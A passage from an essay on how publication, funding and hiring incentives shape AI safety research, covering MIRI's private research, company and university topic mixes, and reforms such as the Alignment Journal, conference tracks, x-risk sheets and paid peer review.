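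Its goal was "deconfusion", which Soares defined as being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He used infinity as an example. A child who asks what happens after subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation is confused in a way that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were, and later mathematicians developed the concepts that resolved the confusion. He thought people were similarly confused about words such as "optimization", and that they could build AGI without ever resolving that confusion.

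Such research would have done badly at a conference, because reviewers who judge merit by performance would have had no results to score. Soares conceded that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. He said the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon, and guessed that most outsiders would find them of no practical interest.

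Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main focus, and some of the staff left. Soares did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year on all its activities, and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

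Because the research was private, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Reviewers might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, though they could not have made the subject easier. The private project had no test comparable to the outside review that MIRI's published paper on logical induction had passed.

Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to know what MIRI studied. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* originally stated that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine learning agenda. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that its researchers looked at the agenda's problems only periodically, because they had mostly not found them tractable enough.

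According to McLean, Ajeya Cotra thought safety groups such as MIRI kept results private because they feared the results would help developers build more capable AI or add to the hype. She considered secrecy a sign of weak results, since secret research gets little outside feedback and a group with impressive findings would be tempted to share them. The second reason is less convincing, because a group that sincerely fears its findings are dangerous has more reason to hide them when they are impressive.

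The project also ended partly because Soares thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. A belief in short timelines can therefore discourage slow research, much as a tenure clock does. It can also discourage writing. Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that people who expect AGI to take off within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing". A participant in Krueger's thread drew the opposite conclusion, saying that researchers had always planned to communicate their work when the time was right, and had now run out of time.

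### What AI companies study

AI companies have other reasons to prefer some safety topics. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical research on developing AI without large-scale risks of misuse or accidents. The table compares their figures with those for the conference papers from 2019 to 2026.

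| Topic | Company papers | Conference safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and scalable oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% |
| Safety or dangerous-capability evaluations | 11% | 2% |
| Agent foundations (for companies, includes other "safety by design") | 3% | 1% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
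| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

The two counts use different definitions and periods, and some company papers appear in both. Even so, human feedback, interpretability and robustness are the most common topics in both, while agent foundations, model organisms and control are rare. Company researchers' pay doesn't depend on conferences, so something else must be able to produce this pattern.

Delaney and colleagues considered how reputation, regulation and usefulness to products might shape companies' safety research. All three give companies a reason to study training on human feedback, which makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend people or break rules. Even within that topic, the researchers expected companies to favor methods that work now over speculative ones such as debate. Interpretability is less visible to customers, but it impresses the technical people a company wants to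 hire.

Companies have little incentive to research model organisms. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model risks alarming headlines and may encourage new regulation. If one of its products later causes harm, a court might be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew of the danger. The paper predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless governments, donors or universities supported them. It noted that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms anyway, which suggests that the values of a company's staff sometimes outweigh its incentives.

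The published papers may not accurately reflect what companies study. DeepMind, for example, had done relevant research on interactions between AI systems, but that research fell outside the search criteria. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some results, especially on robustness, because attackers could use them to defeat a model's defenses.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety research from companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six leading US universities, and used a language model to identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. They credited each institution on a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

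Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. Papers on uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk. They want more research on harms from products already in use, and they object to the attention given to speculative dangers, which Skade wanted to increase.

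By one count, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Part of that gap must reflect the companies' fame and computing power, but it still gives professors and students who want citations a reason to work on the same topics as the companies, so company priorities affect the mix of topics in universities.

### Company publication review

Researchers can post a paper online after a conference rejects it, but a company can keep its staff's papers private by refusing to clear them. Transformer reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI became stricter about what staff could publish from around 2022, as they began to sell products. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's public papers between 2023 and 2024, which may reflect competition and the company's growing focus on its Gemini models.

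A former OpenAI employee said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, with few about its rigor.

Suppose a company's staff could start ten projects that would flatter the company and ten that would embarrass it, and that reviewers approve 90% of the first kind for publication and 45% of the second. If staff carry out all 20, two thirds of the published papers will be flattering. If they anticipate the review and never start half of the embarrassing projects, the share rises to 80%. Reviewers' decisions alone would not explain the increase, because reviewers never saw the projects that staff didn't start.

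This kind of company review seems most likely to affect research on a model's dangerous tendencies, which is also among the research that conferences publish least. A researcher who leaves a university for a company to escape peer reviewers' tastes might therefore find the same topics discouraged there for a different reason.

### How much universities already contribute

The pull toward publishable topics matters less if universities already do much of the valuable safety research. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* is a 2020 attempt to estimate their share. The estimate starts with roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and relies on a guess about how much of their work would help to control AGI.

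The estimate counts both research on the safety of current systems and research on capabilities that happens to improve safety, but only to the extent that either would carry over to AGI. In symbols, the relevant share of the field is

*S* × *L* + *C* × *O* × *L*,

where *S* and *C* are the shares of AI research on short-term safety and on capabilities, *O* is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and *L* is the part of short-term safety research that carries over.

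If, for illustration, *S* is 5%, *C* is 95%, *O* is 5% and *L* is 20%, the relevant share is about 2%, or 1,755 of 90,000 academics. Under the post's assumption that this incidental work is 80% less effective than deliberate work on AGI, they are equivalent to 351 dedicated researchers. If there are 100 dedicated researchers, an estimate from one of the post's sources, academics do 78% of the valuable work. If only 5% of short-term safety research carries over, their share falls to 47%.

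A commenter called Buck thought that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the valuable work, because research by people trying to do something else probably helps little with the core problems. In the example, that figure would mean that incidental academic work is about 98% less effective, not 80%. Another commenter thought the loss from working without the right motivation might be as little as 10%, but would not be too surprised by 98%. These estimates differ too much to settle how much university research contributes. After reading the replies, the post's author wrote that the numbers were wrong overall but the argument was sound.

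A large total contribution from universities can also hide a gap. According to one reply, some parts of the safety problem are complements, so solving robustness does not make up for failing to solve alignment. If universities do a lot of robustness research and little alignment research, the main danger remains.

The estimate's author guessed that perhaps a third of dedicated safety research took place at universities and counted it as dedicated work, so the estimate does not divide the field by employer. A professor can think about AGI as well as a nonprofit employee can. The disagreement with Buck is therefore mostly about whether people need to be thinking about AGI to do useful work on it.

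### Whether topics differ by setting

Research topics differ between settings. Universities do nearly all the research on ethics and bias, companies do more on evaluation, and MIRI pursued mathematics that neither would probably have funded. Research on control also came largely from outside universities and companies. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about control, by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and others, and control's two leading advocates worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Donors who already worry about catastrophe can pay for such work before it is established at conferences.

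Hiring may explain much of this. Soares wrote that MIRI had needed an extremely close match in research taste from the people it hired for agent foundations. Anyone with other interests would have been unlikely to get a job there, so its research topics reflect whom it hired as well as its freedom from conferences. These hiring choices also have lasting effects. When MIRI later turned to policy, a commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff it may have recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do such different work.

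People at the same organization also chose different topics. MIRI's public work for 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals for aligning AI built with current methods. The two differed mainly in what they thought would help, since both worked under the same disclosure policy and neither needed conference papers to keep his job.

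Beliefs about AI could therefore explain much of the difference between settings. According to a reply to the 2020 estimate, dedicated safety researchers had moved away from agent foundations mainly because they feared that larger versions of current models would become dangerous. Someone who believes that has a reason to study current models wherever they work.

Conference rewards probably have their largest effect on people who share those concerns but need an academic career. If the guess that a third of dedicated researchers work at universities is right, and the rewards changed the topics of half of them, that would be about a sixth of all dedicated researchers. Including fellows and independent researchers who publish to get hired would raise the figure.

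## Attempts to change the incentives

Anyone who wants an academic job has to earn rewards that hiring committees recognize. Some reforms create new rewards for neglected work, and others pay researchers without judging a planned paper. One requires authors to explain how their work relates to catastrophe. If the complaint about incentives is right, changing the rewards should change what people study or who stays in the field, so these reforms also test that complaint.

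### A journal for alignment theory

The people who built the Alignment Forum chose a website over a journal or conference because they thought it could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. In 2026 another group of alignment researchers started a journal, the Alignment Journal. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay manage it, and a board of eight senior editors decides what to accept. In a post about their plans, the team wrote that only the most popular work gets deep expert review on forums and that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities. They thought workshops filtered poorly for quality and didn't provide the formal publications that careers depend on.

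The journal is meant to address the unequal rewards for different topics, starting with theory and foundations. A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, an impossibility result or a conceptual argument precise enough to be shown wrong. The editors especially welcome work on decision theory, agent foundations, moral philosophy and economic mechanism design. They will also consider experiments that test such a claim, and rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models.

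The editors will turn away much of what the big conferences accept. They will reject without review benchmark papers, attacks and defenses that don't engage with theory, and tests of model capabilities or tendencies that bring no conceptual advance. They will also decline interpretability papers that report what was inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

To be accepted by the journal, a paper must be correct and give insight, and at least some alignment researchers should find it the most valuable thing to read now. The last criterion helps small topics, because a paper needs only a few interested readers. The editors also want more negative results, including attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Alice, the researcher in Wentworth's story who learned why eliciting latent knowledge was so difficult, could publish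 that obstacle in the journal if she could state it precisely. Christiano, who has worked on eliciting latent knowledge, is one of the journal's seven advisors.

The journal does much less for someone who spends years on experiments with deceptive models and has no theory to test. It is also unlikely to review governance research for now. When a reader asked whether it would take speculative philosophy, an organizer replied that being seen as even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical field. Its editors don't have to please conference reviewers, but they need academics to respect the journal, which limits how unusual its papers can be.

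### Paying for better reviews

Authors can submit at any time, so a three-year project does not have to fit conference deadlines. They must normally post a preprint first. The editors list papers under review on the website, any researcher can volunteer to review one, and the editors check each volunteer's expertise. Open volunteering could help with topics that few conference reviewers understand. It may not make acceptance easier, because evaluators in the medical grant experiment gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field.

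When the editors accept a paper, one reviewer writes a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors who object to the summary can withdraw the paper. A hiring committee that knows nothing about decision theory would have a few paragraphs from an expert, as well as knowing that the paper was accepted.

The team tried this at ODYSSEY, the 2025 edition of ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment, and reported very little conflict between authors and reviewers. In one ODYSSEY paper, Demski examines when an agent would have no reason to rewrite its own way of making decisions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers who expect new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He also thought the paper's definition of a fair decision problem could help the whole subject, and he recommended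 the paper to anyone interested in evaluating decision theories. A reviewer at another conference could have rejected the paper for lack of novelty based on the same observations.

ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the summary, which came to about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The team could not tell how much of the promptness was due to the money and how much to the conference deadlines.

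The journal plans to pay more, roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and an average of about $3,000 per paper. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer would earn a base fee of $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. The reviewer would earn another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for the summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper that arrives two weeks early and leads to the summary would earn $1,500.

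Reviewing 30 papers at $3,000 each would cost $90,000, less than a US graduate student costs in a year. Finding good reviewers is harder than finding the money to pay them. The team admits that payments could cause disputes over quality, tempt editors to favor friends or look like another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some government researchers and foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal will offer to donate their fee to charity. The team treats the payments as an experiment that it may change or scrap.

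Another journal, outside AI safety, pays $100 per review from the £1,950 fee it charges authors for each accepted paper. According to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?*, it has published 50 papers, rejects about 60% of submissions and has more than 500 registered reviewers. So a journal that pays reviewers can attract them, though this doesn't show whether their reviews are better. The alignment team plans to charge authors nothing and so depends on donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

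As part of its plans for automation, the Alignment Journal team proposes to show reviewers an AI-written report only after they have submitted their own. This would keep a single model's output from shaping every reviewer's first impression, though a chatbot may still influence reviewers who consult one privately before submitting.

### Whether the journal will help anyone get a job

*The Alignment Journal* first took submissions from invited authors, then opened to everyone in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its homepage lists four papers under review and none published. One studies when a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions. Another examines when optimizing an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe. The third proves that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment, and the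 last reviews the limitations of proposed ways to control superintelligent AI. The four papers need nine reviewers in total and have three.

These are the kinds of papers the editors asked for, but some might have found a publisher anyway. NeurIPS accepted Turner's theorem on power-seeking, for example. The editors could find out what the journal adds by asking authors where they would otherwise have sent their papers and whether they would have started the projects without the journal.

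The journal's effect on careers depends on whether hiring committees count its papers. In the earlier example of a four-paper hiring rule, 5.6% of researchers qualified on a topic where each project had a 0.2 chance of acceptance. If the journal raised that chance to 0.4 and every committee counted its papers in full, 40.6% would qualify. If only half of the committees counted them, a researcher's chance of qualifying, averaged across committees, would be about 23%. If none did, it would still be 5.6%.

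CSRankings does not count even *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so a new specialist journal is unlikely to count there soon. Authors who publish in the new journal also cannot publish the same work elsewhere, though its editors will consider a greatly expanded version of a conference paper. The safest course for a student may therefore be to write for a conference first and for the journal later, and conference reviewers would then still influence the choice of project.

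### Tracks and conferences for safety work

A special track lets researchers publish under the name of a conference that committees already recognize. AAAI, a large general AI conference, added a track on AI alignment in 2025. In 2024, ICML opened a track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not present a new method, and NeurIPS did the same in 2025. Karl and colleagues' argument for publishing negative results appeared in ICML's track.

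Position-paper tracks don't require a paper to score better than earlier methods, a requirement that Karl's team criticized, so researchers can submit conceptual arguments about deceptive AI. But reviewers still come mostly from mainstream machine learning, and the format gives them no reason to consider human extinction an important subject. A position paper also has to make a case to a wide audience, which does not suit a long proof or a report on a failed approach. Hiring committees may give it less credit than a main-track paper.

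An alignment track deals with the topic more directly, because its organizers can look for reviewers who know the literature. Its effect on the mix of topics depends on which papers it accepts. If it fills up with the kinds of alignment training and interpretability papers that already do well at the big conferences, as could easily happen, it would give authors on popular safety topics one more place to publish without narrowing the gap between those topics and agent foundations.

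Separate safety conferences can choose all of their reviewers. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) suits work on attacks, defenses and privacy. The conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where Roytburg and Miller's paper appeared, covers a broader range of topics. This may help safety and ethics researchers understand each other, but it does not guarantee that a paper about losing control of AI will get reviewers who know the subject. Hiring committees also have less reason to be impressed by a paper at a young conference than by one at NeurIPS.

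AI for social impact already has its own tracks, but career pressure there still discourages long projects with communities. A dedicated track makes finished work easier to publish, but a student whose project may take years still faces the same deadlines in the meantime.

### The x-risk sheet

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks, a coauthor of *Safetywashing*, and Mantas Mazeika proposed a questionnaire called an x-risk sheet. Researchers attach it to a paper to explain how the work relates to existential risk and whether it mainly makes AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to add as little as possible to AI's general abilities. The sheet targets researchers who, like Wentworth's Carol, never ask whether their work helps, but it doesn't make neglected topics easier to publish.

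One critic expected authors to fill the questionnaire with plausible stories, and found the one attached to a paper on forecasting unconvincing. The critic also imagined professors approving work because its authors had ticked the right boxes. Thomas Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks and posts on the forums as ThomasW, agreed that people would exploit the questionnaire, but thought they were much more likely to exploit social influence, blog posts and vagueness. He argued that without a questionnaire, the forecasting researchers would still tell people and funders that their paper was relevant to safety, and critics would have nothing in writing to argue against.

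Woodside also thought that a fixed set of questions would stop authors from changing their explanation to suit the listener. Those whose work mostly improves capabilities would have to admit it or make an argument that others could refute. He conceded that no questionnaire could help a funder who only looked at the ticked boxes. He would be a bit worried if every conference required the sheets, because researchers with no interest in safety might start to talk about it. He preferred to require them only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety money.

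The forecasting paper shows that some authors have used the sheet and that it can prompt specific criticism, but not that it changed what anyone studied. Readers also need to tell good answers from bad ones, which may be hard when people disagree about a paper's relevance to existential risk. An experiment could give specialists the same papers with and without the sheets. If the sheets helped them agree about which papers mattered, funders would have a reason to ask for them, but a persuasive sheet might also make specialists agree that an irrelevant paper mattered.

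### Paying people or finished work

Some safety funders have funded people rather than particular papers. Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship supported PhD students in this way, much as HHMI supports medical scientists, though HHMI chooses scientists with far longer records. Skade thought the fellows' papers had little to do with AI safety. If secure funding were enough to change what people study, those papers should have looked more unusual than they did. But while a fellowship frees students from relying on an advisor's grant, they still have to find jobs after their PhDs, and hiring committees still count papers.

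Funders can also pay for work after they have seen it. Woodside helped judge a contest that gave prizes for short arguments about the dangers of AI. He said the judges ignored entrants' names and forum votes, but acknowledged that popular forum writers might still do better because they may write better. The judges published roughly the best tenth of the entries, about 80, and did not think they had enough data to rank those accurately. If short arguments are this hard to rank, the long-term value of research must be much harder to judge.

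Rewards for finished work also leave the researcher to bear the risk. Suppose a project takes a year, costs $100,000 in lost salary and has a 10% chance of winning a prize. The prize would have to be $1 million for the researcher to break even on average, and nine out of ten researchers would still earn nothing. People with savings or tenure could take that risk more easily than students or independent researchers. A smaller award for papers that have already proved useful would avoid some of this problem. The journal may recognize one or two papers some time after publication, for example as paper of the year, but such an award adds prestige for researchers whose careers someone else has already funded.

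The earlier proposal to fund research that forecasters expect MIRI to like would pay researchers up front, but it would give them a new incentive to choose work that suits MIRI's tastes.

### What would count as success

A separate journal can protect unusual work but may not help researchers get jobs. A track at a famous conference helps more with jobs, but it still relies on mainstream reviewers. The evidence that a reform is working would therefore differ between the two.

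| Reform | What could make it fail | Result that would show it working |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Journal | Hiring committees ignore it | Theorists who publish there find research jobs more often than similar theorists did before |
| Alignment and position-paper tracks | They fill with topics that were already easy to publish | Papers on scheming or agent foundations make up a larger share than they do in the main track |
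| SaTML and the safe and ethical AI conference | Authors send them only what larger conferences rejected | Authors choose them first, and work on catastrophe gets reviewers who know the subject |
| X-risk sheet | Authors learn to write plausible stories | Funders turn down some papers because of the answers, and later reviewers agree with them |
| Funding for people | Fellows still write for hiring committees | Fellows take up slower or less publishable questions than narrowly rejected applicants |
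| Prizes for finished work | Only people with secure incomes can compete | Newcomers start projects that they would otherwise have dropped |

Most of these results will take years to appear, but researchers could study the attitudes of hiring committees now by sending professors invented résumés that differ only in whether one theory paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, its position-paper track or the Alignment Journal. They would need about 175 ratings of each version to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions with 80% power at the 5% level. Professors who know they are in a study may be more generous to an unfamiliar journal than a committee with hundreds of applicants, so the experiment would probably understate the penalty for publishing in one.

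A reform could also raise the rewards without changing the field. If committees came to respect the journal but theorists kept leaving at the same rate, short grants or a lack of progress would be more likely explanations than publication. If newcomers with secure funding and a place to publish still avoided the hardest questions, that would support Wentworth's account of the flinch.
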